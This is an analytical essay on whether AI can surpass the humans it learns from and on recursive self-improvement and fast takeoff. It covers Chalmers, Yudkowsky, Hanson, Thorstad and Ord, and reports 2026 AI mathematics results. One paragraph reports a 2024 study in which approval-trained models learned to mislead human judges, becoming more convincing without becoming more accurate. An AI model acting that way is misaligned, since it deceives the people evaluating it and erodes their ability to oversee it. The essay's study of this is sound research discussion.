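In his essay, Chollet points out that no human brain has designed an intelligence greater than itself, but he concedes that people working together gradually build problem-solving systems greater than themselves. He argues against the idea that a lone machine could raise its own intelligence unaided. A superhuman machine that thousands of people took decades to build would be consistent with everything he says.

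### Simple beginnings

Evolution is the clearest case of a process whose products surpass it. It has no concepts or foresight and selects only for reproductive success, yet it produced people, who have designed radios, vaccines and Moon rockets. So a mind's origins don't automatically limit what it can design.

In mathematics, a few starting concepts can be enough to express a great deal. People began with counting and measuring, and mathematicians can now define nearly all the objects they study from a single undefined notion, membership of a set. Zero is the set with no members, one is the set whose only member is zero, and two is the set whose members are zero and one. Later definitions build on earlier ones to reach fractions, curves and spaces with infinitely many dimensions. A machine that starts with human concepts can likewise define new ones and build on them.

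A sceptic can reply that expressing something is easier than finding it. The alphabet can express every book anyone will ever write, but there are about 3 × 10^141 ways to arrange 100 letters, so a blind search for one particular passage of that length would in practice never end. The search becomes easy if a test gives partial credit by reporting how many letters are in the right place. The searcher can then fix one position at a time and will need at most 2,600 tries.

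Few real problems come with such generous hints, but the example still shows what is wrong with the third premise. Trial and error may always be necessary, but the number of trials can vary enormously depending on how well the searcher chooses what to try. Campbell accepted that people use shortcuts, but held that the shortcuts are themselves knowledge that somebody gained by earlier blind trials. If so, a machine that learns from people inherits the results of those trials, and its human origins give it a head start.

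Evolution needed about four billion years of trials to produce humans. The sceptic can fairly cite this in support of the third premise. How strongly it supports the premise depends on how quickly a machine can run its own trials and how much it learns from each.

### Learning from human text and human games

Yudkowsky argued in a 2023 post, *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, that a language model trained on human writing need not be limited to the ability of the people who wrote it, because predicting text can take more ability than writing it. The model learns by predicting the next piece of a text. Suppose the text is "8,051 = 83 × 97". The writer could start with the two primes and multiply them, which is easy. A model that has read only as far as the equals sign has to work out the primes, which is harder. For numbers with many hundreds of digits, nobody knows how to find the factors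 on an ordinary computer.

In 2022 Buck Shlegeris and colleagues compared people with language models at predicting the next piece of ordinary text. The people did consistently worse than even fairly small models. But this superhuman skill didn't make those models superhuman at anything else. The task leaves room for abilities beyond human ones, but it doesn't guarantee that training will produce them. A good predictor also has to predict mistakes, so given the start of a game between weak chess players, it should continue with weak moves.

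In the 2024 paper *Transcendence*, Edwin Zhang and colleagues tested whether a model can outplay the people it learns from. They trained language models to predict the next move in records of online chess games, limiting each model to games between players below a certain rating. They then measured how well the models played against the chess program Stockfish. Models trained on players rated up to 1,000 or up to 1,300 reached a rating of about 1,500. A model trained on players rated up to 1,500 didn't outperform those players.

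The models did best when they chose the move they considered most likely instead of playing each move as often as people do. A setting called *temperature* controls this. A model that gives a move probability *p* plays it with probability proportional to *p*^(1/*T*), where *T* is the temperature. Suppose 40% of players choose the right move in some position, and 30% choose each of two wrong moves. The model is right 40% of the time at a temperature of 1, and about 90% of the time at 0.1. Weak players make different mistakes, and a low temperature removes the mistakes that most of them don't share.

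This shows that a model can outplay everyone it learned from. But it works like a vote, so it fails wherever most of the voters make the same mistake. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the third model didn't improve because its training games were not varied enough. A vote among all human experts might beat each of them, but it would not discover something that none of them had any idea of.

Data can also come from people without consisting of human opinions. AlphaFold learned from about 170,000 protein structures that scientists had measured. These data came from people only in the sense that people collected them, because the shapes of the proteins came from nature. AlphaFold learned to predict those shapes better than any human expert could have.

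### AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo Zero learned Go without human examples. DeepMind gave it the rules, a neural network and a method for searching through possible moves. It began by playing at random against itself. Before each move it ran 1,600 simulated lines of play, and the network then learned to predict which move the search would choose and who would win. As the network improved, so did the search, which gave the network better examples to learn from.

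AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in three days, then won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. For comparison, David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind trained the same kind of network on moves by human experts. That network was better at predicting what experts would play, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours.

AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many standard sequences that Go players use in the corners of the board, and later dropped some of them for variations that people had not used. It also learned the *ladder*, a zigzag chase that captures stones, only late in its training, whereas human beginners usually learn it in one of their first lessons.

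The case refutes the second premise as a general rule. People wrote the rules of Go, but they didn't need to know the best way to win in order to define winning. The scoring rule still worked at levels of play that no human had reached, because counting territory doesn't require judging whether a move was wise. The third premise is better supported, since the program did make millions of trials, most of them bad at first. But it made them in days, while people have played Go for well over two thousand years.

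Skill at Go is unusually easy to test, because the rules never change and a computer can play a whole game in seconds. Few problems are that easy to test, but some have tests that depend almost as little on human opinion. A proof checker such as Lean can verify a mathematical proof, and a programmer can run a program to see whether it gives the right output. Experiments are slower, and a drug trial can take years, but whether the patients recover doesn't depend on what the researchers expected. People usually choose what to test for, and can choose badly, but they don't have to know the answer in advance.

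### Does reinforcement learning add new abilities?

AlphaGo Zero learned by *reinforcement learning*, which makes a program more likely to repeat whatever led to success. Since 2024, AI companies have used a similar method to make language models better at mathematics and programming. They start with a *base model* that has learned to predict text, have it attempt problems whose answers a computer can check, and reward the attempts that succeed. Many researchers hoped that language models would find new ways of reasoning, as the Go program had found new ways of playing.

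Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this hope in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* using *pass@k*, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of *k* attempts is correct. If a model succeeds with probability *p* on each attempt, its chance of passing is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

Suppose a test has two problems, and the base model solves each 2% of the time. Reinforcement learning raises its success rate to 90% on the first problem but lowers it to zero on the second.

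| Model | One attempt | 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 2% | 92% |
| After reinforcement learning | 45% | 50% |

The figures are averages over the two problems. After training, the model looks far better on a single attempt, but it can no longer solve a problem it used to solve occasionally.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in several families of models. On every mathematics benchmark they used, the trained models did better when given one attempt, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On the Minerva benchmark, for example, a base model with 32 billion parameters led by about nine percentage points at 128 attempts. Six training methods gave similar results.

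Lucky guesses could have inflated the base models' scores, so the researchers read the reasoning behind the models' correct answers to the hardest problems. On one set of school problems, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 it got right, and the trained model had one for 23 of 25. The researchers concluded that current reinforcement learning makes a model more reliable at what it can already do but doesn't extend the range of problems it can solve. Training a model on a stronger model's answers did extend that range.

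This is the best experimental support for the human-origins argument, because the base model's abilities come from text that people wrote. But pass@k is a very generous standard for the base model. A student who gets one answer right in 128 tries, and can't tell which one, has not solved the problem in any useful sense. Yue and colleagues mention that with an astronomical number of tries, even random symbols would include the right answer. They thought that longer training and more interaction with an environment might do what the methods of the time could not.

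Later in 2025, Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia tried longer training. In *ProRL*, they trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on 136,000 problems covering mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. On some tasks the trained model succeeded where its starting model failed however many attempts it had. The range of problems the model could solve grew most where the starting model had been weak. On some mathematics tests, where the starting model had been strong, the range still narrowed, as in the earlier study.

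In another reply, Xumeng Wen and colleagues (2025) counted an attempt as correct only if both its answer and its reasoning were correct, and used another AI model to judge the reasoning. By this measure, a trained model stayed ahead of its base model on recent competition problems, even with many attempts. This suggests that lucky guesses had mattered more on those problems than on the ones that Yue and colleagues checked by hand.

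More recently, *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argued that training can take a model beyond its base if the problems are set in a planned order, called a curriculum. To see why the order could matter, suppose a problem takes two unfamiliar steps and the model gets each right one time in 1,000. It will solve the whole problem about once in a million attempts, so it will hardly ever get a reward to learn from. If it first practises each step separately until it succeeds half the time, it will solve the whole problem one time in four.

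So the limit that Yue and colleagues found seems to apply to particular training methods rather than to reinforcement learning in general. But these experiments used fairly small models and problems with known answers. Unsolved problems are a better test of whether a machine can go beyond what people know.

### The mathematics of 2026

In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems in mathematics by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 were solved in the six months before early December 2026, more than were solved from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a single year was four. djbinder calls AI systems "superhuman" at finding solutions to open problems.

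OpenAI released many of these results on one day, 6 October, in 722 papers on 372 open problems. According to Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, an unreleased model had attempted about 4,000 problems, so it made progress on about 9% of them. It fully solved 63% of the 372 and settled special cases of another 27%. The average result took about three hours of ordinary computing, which Leech et al. estimate very roughly cost $100 to $1,000.

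One of the papers concerns the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. A formula gives the approximate number of primes below any number *x*. If the hypothesis is true, the error is never much more than √*x*, which is about 100 million for *x* = 10^16. The OpenAI paper proved a weaker limit of roughly *x*^(7/8), or about 100 trillion for the same *x*, which was still far beyond what people had proved. The mathematician Tim Santens, in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), wrote that he had thought such a result was "complete science fiction".

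Six weeks later, on 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the full hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The first version was about 17 million lines of Lean. Five days later, Claude and people at Anthropic had a version of about 76,000 lines. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that six different checking programs accepted the short version, and that it rests only on Lean's three standard axioms. People chose those axioms long before anyone had the proof, so it is a good example of how much can follow from a few human starting points.

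Forecasters had not expected a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis so soon. As recently as July, users of the forecasting site Metaculus put the date in the 2040s, and just before the announcement they still put it around 2035 (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*).

These successes can make AI look more reliable than it is. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AI models the same 68 open problems posed by Paul Erdős, with $300 of computing for each problem and no human help. GPT-6 Astra scored 3% and the others scored zero. Bloom had picked the problems partly for their difficulty, and people had failed to solve them too. A system can fail to solve most such problems and still be superhuman, but the low success rate fits the view that discovery takes many failed trials.

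### How much new theory did the results need?

A defender of the human-origins argument can accept all these proofs and still say that the machines only recombined human ideas. A solution can be anything from a copy of an existing proof to an entirely new method. Adamczewski and Bloom cite a lecture in which the mathematician Terence Tao warned that it is often unclear how much of an AI solution was already in the literature. They also say that recombining known techniques can be legitimate research.

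The October papers contain a lot of recombination. Roman Sauer, one of the mathematicians who wrote to Proofs and Prompts, found a favourite trick of his in the solutions to two very different problems. The trick replaces a geometric object with one from a distant branch of mathematics. Sauer still called the solutions "deeply creative". The paper on the primes includes a new sieve, a tool for estimating how many numbers remain when certain multiples are removed. But according to Leech and colleagues, the paper presents its contribution as making two existing methods compatible.

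Another of the papers is about whether any algorithm can tell, for every polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, if it has a solution in fractions. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no algorithm can do this for solutions in whole numbers. They hoped to extend the result to fractions by using a certain kind of formula to pick out the whole numbers among them, but nobody found one. As Leech and colleagues explain, the model's proof avoids this obstacle by not defining the whole numbers at all. It abandons the approach that had shaped how human experts understood the problem.

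Alpöge describes the proof of the Riemann hypothesis as a mixture of old and new. The proof derives from a method that Sergei Stepanov published in 1969 for a simpler relative of the hypothesis. To find an upper limit on the number of solutions to an equation, Stepanov built a polynomial with a repeated zero at every solution. A polynomial of degree 1,000 can have at most 1,000 zeros, counting repeats, so if it has ten at each solution, there can be at most 100 solutions.

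The difficulty was finding a counterpart to the repeated zeros when studying ordinary primes. Alpöge thought of combining two approaches, one of them new, that worked in a toy version of the problem. Claude then worked out much of the argument and proposed how long a chain of constructions called theta lifts it would need. In the letter that Mowshowitz quotes, Alpöge writes that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

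So people still contributed, and they contributed more to the Riemann proof than to most of the October results. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, a single AI agent produced almost all of the October results from a single prompt. The result about primes was an exception that did not come from the standard procedure.

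Mathematicians also combine known ideas most of the time. Sauer repeats the common wisdom that each of them has only a few tricks and applies them again and again. If recombining human ideas is a limit, human mathematicians share it, and it doesn't rule out a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. People have also started to use ideas from AI. In May, an OpenAI model disproved a 1946 conjecture about distances between points. A week later, people adapted the model's technique to disprove another major conjecture, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings*.

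People posed the problems behind the results of 2026, so those results don't show a machine deciding what mathematics should be about. In *Evaluating mathematical merit*, Guo (2026) counts choosing a problem, creating concepts and organising a theory among the indispensable human contributions that deserve credit. Guo also includes finding a decisive reformulation, which is close to what the model did with the question about fractions.

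The mathematician David Bessis makes a similar point in *The fall of the theorem economy* (2026), where he describes one of his best theorems as shockingly easy to prove once the preliminaries are right. Most of the achievement was in finding the concepts, which earns little credit in a contest to prove existing conjectures. In *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, Collas (2026) goes further, calling theorems and proofs only the residue of mathematics and human understanding its real product. By that definition, no machine could outdo us at mathematics just by proving more theorems.

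Fruitful concepts make proofs shorter and connect problems that seemed unrelated. A machine can't check a concept's fruitfulness line by line, as it can a proof, but it could look for these signs in its own concepts. The signs are less reliable than a proof checker and easier to produce with useless concepts.

### Where nothing outside checks the answer

According to Mowshowitz, Yudkowsky wrote after the Riemann proof that the same methods should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". The human-origins argument is strongest where nobody has such a test. In philosophy, the arts and much of politics, developers mostly have to rely on human approval. A machine that learns from approval may stop improving once its judges can no longer tell better from worse.

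A model trained on human approval may even learn to fool its judges. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues (2024) trained language models this way, then gave people a few minutes to judge the models' answers to questions about long texts and their solutions to programming problems. After the training, the judges accepted wrong answers more often, by 24 percentage points on the texts and 18 on the programs. The models had become more convincing without becoming more accurate. Wen and colleagues could discover this only because the tasks had known answers. In ethics, where we lack such answers, we might be unable to tell whether a machine had become wiser or only more persuasive.

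People can often recognise a good answer that they could not have produced. For a long time, many philosophers took knowledge to be true belief with a good justification. In 1963 Edmund Gettier published a three-page paper with two counterexamples. In another case of this kind, someone reads the time from a clock that stopped exactly 12 hours ago. Their belief about the time is reasonable, but it is true only by luck. Most philosophers soon agreed that this isn't knowledge, without needing an experiment or a proof checker. A machine that regularly produced arguments as good as Gettier's would be superhuman at this kind of philosophy, as judged by human philosophers.

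AI systems can also help people judge. Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) had people answer questions about stories that they were not allowed to read. They were right 60% of the time without help, and 88% of the time when two AI models that had read the story argued for different answers and quoted from it. The method helped people recognise correct answers they would otherwise have missed, but it relied on quotations that a computer had checked against the text, and there is less to quote in a dispute about justice.

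Policy is partly testable. Whether a new tax will reduce smoking is a question of fact, though the answer may take years and other causes may obscure it. A machine could build up a record of such forecasts and prove more accurate than any economist. But accurate forecasts don't settle whether having fewer smokers is worth the loss of freedom, which is a value judgment. An adviser with superhuman forecasting ability and ordinary judgment about values could still do a great deal of good or harm.

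People have also made progress in fields without a reliable test, such as ethics. Evolution selected our ancestors for survival and reproduction, not for moral philosophy, yet their descendants came to condemn slavery after accepting it for thousands of years. A machine may also be able to do what made this change possible, such as noticing inconsistencies and listening to the victims. Abilities it gained in testable fields, like following a long argument, could also carry over. The human-origins argument gives no reason why this should work for people and not for a machine, but there is much less evidence that it would work for a machine here than in mathematics.

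The meaning of "beyond human" is least clear in matters of taste. If it means writing novels that readers prefer to any human's, publishers could test the claim by selling them. If it means writing novels whose merits people will see only after a century, the idea still makes sense, since critics have often come to admire work they once mocked. But suppose a machine admires patterns of noise that no human will ever enjoy, even after long study. Someone who believes that beauty exists independently of any audience can say that the machine may perceive beauty that we can't. For anyone else, the machine's taste is different from ours but not better.

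## Self-improvement and fast takeoff

A machine that can go far beyond human ideas might still need centuries to do so. People who expect a *fast takeoff* think that AI will go from about human level to far beyond it within hours, weeks or months. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, quotes Bostrom's definition of a fast takeoff as lasting "minutes, hours, or days" and Yudkowsky's as "weeks or less". Both expect the speed to come from *recursive self-improvement*, in which each AI system helps build a better one.

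The prediction that intelligence will explode seems to assume more about intelligence than the definitions of superhuman intelligence do. Comparing a machine with people task by task is enough to say that it outperforms them at nearly all intellectual tasks. But predicting an explosion apparently requires treating intelligence as a quantity that can grow, with a rule linking the amount a system has to the amount it can give its successor.

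### From Good to Chalmers

In 1965, Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that surpasses every person at every intellectual activity. He argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines, and there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.

An ultraintelligent machine must be able to design a machine better than itself, or self-improvement ends after one step. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, supplies the missing argument that it can. If people designed the first ultraintelligent machine, and it is a better designer than they are, then it can design something better than anything they could design. Since the machine is one of the things they could design, it can design something better than itself.

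Good compared the machine with "any man however clever", but no single person would have built it. A machine that outdoes every individual engineer may still be a worse designer than the many thousands of people who made its chips, software and training data. Running a million copies might make up for this, but then some of what Good attributed to cleverness would come from the number of copies.

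Chalmers sets out the argument in three premises. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse.

1. There will be AI.
2. If there is AI, there will soon be AI+.
3. If there is AI+, there will soon be AI++.
4. So there will be AI++.

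Each premise is qualified with "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops a system from using its ability to create intelligent systems, such as a war or a decision not to build a successor. Chalmers thinks that if the explosion doesn't happen, the most likely reason is a lack of motivation or deliberate prevention.

For the first premise, Chalmers argues that the brain is a machine that people could eventually simulate, and that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight. The second premise depends on how people build AI. If they use a learning algorithm, they can probably improve the algorithm and get a more intelligent system. But a more accurate brain simulation would at best be as intelligent as the person it copies.

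The third premise contains Good's idea. Suppose the first AI+ is more intelligent than its creator by some margin. Chalmers argues that it can create a successor that surpasses it by a similar margin, that the successor can do the same, and so on until there is AI++. This argument relies on what he calls the *proportionality thesis*, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems.

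If every generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, on some agreed measure, the 49th generation is more than 100 times as intelligent as the system that started the process. But if the gains halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, no generation will ever be more than about 21% more intelligent than that first system. How far self-improvement can go depends on which of these patterns is closer to the truth.

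Chalmers considers diminishing returns perhaps the most serious obstacle of this kind, but still finds the thesis plausible. He suggests that a 10% gain in the relevant abilities would lead to breakthroughs that make the next gain larger. His example is Alan Turing, who was only a relatively small amount better as a designer than an average person, but could design a computer when the average person could design nothing important.

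Even if the thesis is true, it doesn't determine how fast the explosion would be. Forty-nine generations take less than a year if each lasts a week, and more than 24 years if each lasts six months. Chalmers defines "soon" as within decades, so the explosion he argues for could be quite slow. His argument supports a fast takeoff only if the generations are also short, which he thinks likely because the machines would run on hardware much faster than brains.

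### Yudkowsky, Hanson and returns on thinking

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky treats self-improvement as a question about investment. A company that reinvests its profits grows at a rate that depends on its returns. Similarly, an AI system can use its thinking to make minds larger, faster or better designed, and those minds can do more thinking. Yudkowsky calls the gain the *return on cognitive reinvestment*. He asks both sides to state what they think the curve of returns looks like and which historical facts would prove them wrong.

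Human evolution is one of Yudkowsky's main pieces of evidence. Natural selection took hundreds of millions of years to get from the first brains to those of apes, and only a few million more to get from our ape-like ancestors to us. If each improvement had been much harder to find than the last, this final stretch should have been very slow. Yudkowsky concludes that improvements were not becoming much harder to find at around the human level. The evidence is indirect, since evolution may have begun to favour intelligence more strongly, and people owe part of their lead over apes to culture.

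Computer chips are another example. For decades engineers doubled the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, while their own brains stayed the same. If the engineers had been programs running on those chips, each doubling would have made them work twice as fast. After the first two-year doubling, the next would have taken one year, the one after that six months, and so on, so an infinite number of doublings would have taken four years in total. The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff published this argument in 1985.

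In a 2008 debate, Yudkowsky compared self-improvement to the first nuclear reactor, in which each neutron led to an average of 1.0006 neutrons in the next generation. At that rate, the reaction takes about 1,155 generations to double, but a generation lasted only about a tenth of a second on average, so it doubled every two minutes. If each neutron had led to slightly less than one new neutron on average, the reaction would have died out. By this analogy, a small difference in returns could determine whether self-improvement accelerates or dies out, and its speed would also depend on the length of a generation.

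The economist Robin Hanson, his opponent in the debate, mainly objected to the idea of a *local* takeoff, in which one project outgrows the rest of the world. Hanson argued that innovation consists of many small advances by many people, who copy from one another and trade. He imagined a company called UberTool that makes tools for making better tools, and plans to take over the world economy by using them on itself. Computer makers have used their own computers to design the next ones for decades, and none has come close to taking over the economy. Hanson also expected AI to need a great deal of separate knowledge, so no single clever design would put one project far ahead.

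Yudkowsky replied that the comparison leaves out the most important part, because UberTool improves its tools but not the human brains that invent them. Once a machine can improve the mind that does the inventing, he argued, past economic growth is a poor guide. Later events partly support both men. Language models acquired many abilities through one general method of training, which is hard to reconcile with Hanson's emphasis on many separate pieces of knowledge. But several companies have built models of similar strength within months of one another, as he would have predicted.

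In 2011 Hanson attacked the concept of intelligence itself in a blog post, *The Betterness Explosion*. He imagined someone who discovers a theory of "betterness" and uses it to become better at everything, including theorising about betterness, until he rules the world. This sounds silly because "better" covers a huge number of unrelated improvements, and no theory provides them all. Hanson suspected the same is true of "intelligence". The strong correlations between language models' abilities are some evidence against this, though they would also appear if developers had to pay for each ability separately, as the "contingent" explanation holds.

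### Thorstad's growth assumptions

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) accepts for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level. He disputes the claim that their intelligence will then grow extremely fast for a long time. He calls the growth assumptions behind this claim "undersupported", which is milder than "implausible", the word he used in an earlier version of the paper (Thorstad 2022).

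Defenders of the claim often have in mind a machine hundreds or thousands of times as intelligent as a human. If intelligence doubled every two years, a thousandfold increase would take 20 years, so most of them assume growth that is faster than exponential. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months. Thorstad points out that such curves often flatten. World population had been growing in this way when a well-known model predicted in 1960 that it would become infinite in 2026.

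Thorstad's main reason for expecting a slowdown is that good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than 40 approved drugs, and by the 2000s it led to less than one. Chip makers kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip from 1971 to 2014, but the productivity of their research fell eighteenfold, so they had to spend far more on it. Thorstad argues that a machine would face the same decline, because the easiest ideas are found first no matter who does the research.

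Bottlenecks are another reason, because the steps that a machine can't speed up limit the whole process, like the hour spent choosing groceries in the shopping example. New factories, materials and power stations all take time. Luuk describes a similar limit on experiments. If one researcher always picks the right hypothesis to test and another does so one time in ten, the first makes discoveries ten times as fast, but greater intelligence can't shorten the tests themselves. Luuk acknowledges that this limits purely digital work much less, because a test may take only seconds.

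Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows more slowly than the computing power behind it. He cites a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential increases in computing power had brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction. The number of transistors on the best chips grew about 33-millionfold between 1972 and 2022. If intelligence grew in proportion to the number of transistors, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent over that period, and anyone who holds this view would have to explain what that means.

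He finds little in the philosophical literature to outweigh these reasons. Turing is a single example from the beginning of computing, before anybody had used up the easy ideas, so the example can't show that returns will stay high for dozens of generations. It also conflates intelligence with skill at design, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than him but unable to design a computer. Bostrom's model assumes that progress gets easier as machines improve, on the grounds that their capacity doubled about every 18 months with roughly constant effort, but the figures for chip research show that the effort was not constant.

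### Replies to Thorstad

In *Rebooting the Singularity*, a reply to such critics, Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought and a co-author separate a strong version of the hypothesis from a weak one. They argue that the weak version would be nearly as worrying for safety and that the objections to it are much less compelling. For example, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) gives a 60% probability that such an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into one. That could be dangerous even if the growth soon stopped and no machine became a thousand times as intelligent as any person.

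Another reply is that growth can accelerate despite diminishing returns. Suppose researchers are trying to make AI software more efficient, and each doubling of efficiency makes further ideas harder to find. With a fixed number of human researchers, suppose the growth rate falls to 71% of its previous value after each doubling. If AI systems do the research instead, each doubling also lets the same computers run twice as many researchers. Suppose these get in one another's way, so that doubling their number increases research output by only 62%. The growth rate after each doubling is then 0.71 × 1.62, or about 1.15 times its previous value, so growth accelerates even though ideas get harder to find just as fast as they did for the humans.

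If ideas get harder more quickly, so that the 71% becomes 54%, growth slows in both cases. The dispute is therefore about the size of these effects, which Thorstad's figures for drugs and chips don't measure for AI research. *When Does Automating Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) presents a model with several linked fields of research, in which explosive growth is more likely still because progress in one field helps the others. The simple version above assumes that AI does all the work and that the computing power needed for experiments doesn't hold it back.

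### Ord's equation

The calculation about efficient software is a special case of an equation that the philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses to classify possible explosions. Let *A* be a system's capability. Its rate of growth is

d*A*/d*t* = *kA*^*r*,

where *k* is a constant and *r* measures how strongly present capability contributes to further progress. The table shows what happens if *A* starts at 1, *k* is 1 and time is in years.

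| *r* | After 0.5 years | After 0.9 years | After 0.99 years | After 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 1.99 | 3 |
| ½ | 1.6 | 2.1 | 2.2 | 4 |
| 1 | 1.6 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 7.4 |
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 100 | No value |

When *r* is 0, capability doesn't help at all, and growth is linear. When *r* is 1, growth is exponential and every doubling takes the same time. When *r* is 2, the first doubling takes six months, the next three months, the next six weeks, and so on. Infinitely many doublings fit into one year, so the curve has a vertical asymptote there and passes every finite level before the year ends. The curve has a vertical asymptote whenever *r* is above 1. If *r* is 1.1, each doubling takes about 93% as long as the one before, and all the doublings together take about 15 times as long as the first.

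Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects capability to become infinite. The equation may fit well for a while and then fail, as an exponential model of bacterial growth does when the food runs out. But he argues that it also misdescribes the process from the start, because it assumes every tiny gain immediately speeds up the next. In reality, somebody has to design, train and test a new system before it can contribute. Ord calls the time this takes the *generation time*.

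Suppose that each generation adds the square of the present capability, which corresponds to an *r* of 2, and that every generation takes six months. Starting from 1, capability goes to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442 in two and a half years. Even growth this fast has no vertical asymptote, because only finitely many generations can happen before any given date, and each adds a finite amount. An asymptote requires the generation time to shrink towards zero fast enough for infinitely many generations to fit into a finite period. Capability can then pass every level within that period, even if each generation adds only one point.

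Generation times probably can't shrink that far. Ord puts them at seconds for rewriting the software around a model, months for changing training methods, and decades for developing a new way of making chips. The very short cycles affect only a small part of the system and would soon run out of improvements. He therefore finds it plausible that growth would speed up as AI takes over the research, settle into a faster exponential once the cycles can't get any shorter, and then level off at some ceiling.

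None of this rules out a fast takeoff. The made-up system above improved by a factor of more than three million without an asymptote. Ord also warns that if AI merely made research ten times as fast, a decade of progress would happen every year, even though the curve would keep the same shape.

### Elo points and odds

Ord's equation treats capability as a number, and Ord recognises two problems with this. People disagree about how to rank AI systems because there is no agreed way to weight different abilities. Even if they agreed on a ranking, they would still have to choose the units. We can know that system C is better than B, and B better than A, without knowing whether the step from B to C is larger than the step from A to B.

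Chess shows how much the units matter. A difference of 400 Elo rating points corresponds to a tenfold change in the odds of winning. If a program starts level with a fixed opponent and gains 100 points a year, its rating rises at a constant rate while its odds of winning grow tenfold every four years (ignoring draws).

| Year | Elo lead | Odds of winning | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
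| 4 | 400 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 8 | 800 | 100 to 1 | 99% |
| 12 | 1,200 | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |

All three columns describe the same games, but progress is linear in Elo and exponential in the odds, while the chance of winning levels off. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo, and Ord notes that one could just as well report this as exponential progress. According to *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), the computer scientist Toby Walsh had argued more generally in 2016 that growth that looks exponential on one measure may look ordinary on another.

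This weakens Thorstad's claim that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains, at least for chess and Go, where the gains are measured in Elo points. It is also a problem for Chalmers's argument. If each generation scores 10% more than the last, the logarithm of the score rises by a fixed amount, which is a shrinking percentage of its current value. The proportionality thesis is then true on the first scale and false on the second. Chalmers concedes that a measure can almost always be rescaled so that his argument fails, and he limits the argument to measures that fit our intuitions about intelligence, but those intuitions give little guidance on whether to use a score or its logarithm.

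Some conclusions about growth still hold when the scale changes. If a quantity passes every finite level by a certain date, so does its logarithm, so an asymptote on one scale is also an asymptote on the other. But the same growth can be exponential, faster than exponential or subject to diminishing returns, depending on the scale.

Even an asymptote can disappear when we switch from a measure with no maximum to one that has a maximum. Suppose a program makes one mistake in 100 tasks, then one in 1,000, and eventually none. The average number of tasks between mistakes goes to infinity, but the share of correct answers only goes from 99% to 100%. Ord thinks something similar is true of the *time horizon*, a popular measure by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The time horizon is the length of the tasks, in human working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate.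 An infinite time horizon would mean that a model never fails at tasks like those in the test, however long they are, but the model could still lack other abilities, such as creativity.

The order and dates of events don't depend on the units used to measure intelligence. Suppose AI systems match the best human AI researchers in March and outperform people at nearly all intellectual tasks by November. The interval is eight months on any scale of intelligence. Defining a fast takeoff this way requires a list of tasks and a human standard for each, which the definition of superhuman intelligence already requires. Units are needed only for claims about the shape of the intelligence curve between the two dates.

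### A takeoff without a single scale

Removing the units doesn't answer the no-single-scale argument, that separate abilities don't add up to an overall amount of intelligence. But Chalmers also restates his argument without general intelligence, so it doesn't require an overall amount for self-improvement to increase. He needs only one ability such that a system with more of it can create systems with still more of it. He calls this ability *G* and suggests programming as an example.

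Skill at AI research is a natural candidate today. An AI system could set off the process by being better than people at AI research, even if it were hopeless at diplomacy, cooking and philosophy. Chalmers notes that a self-improving system needn't start at the human level overall. AI research is also a bundle of skills, such as having ideas, writing code and choosing experiments, but these skills have a common product, which is a better AI system. We can measure how long a system takes, with a given amount of computing power, to build a successor that does better on a fixed set of tests. If the successor takes less time to do the same on an equally hard set, research ability has grown in the sense that matters here.

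Growth models of this kind often leave out intelligence. In the example about efficient software, growth means that the same computers can run more AI researchers. Ord calls the result a labour explosion, because there could be far more researchers without any of them becoming cleverer.

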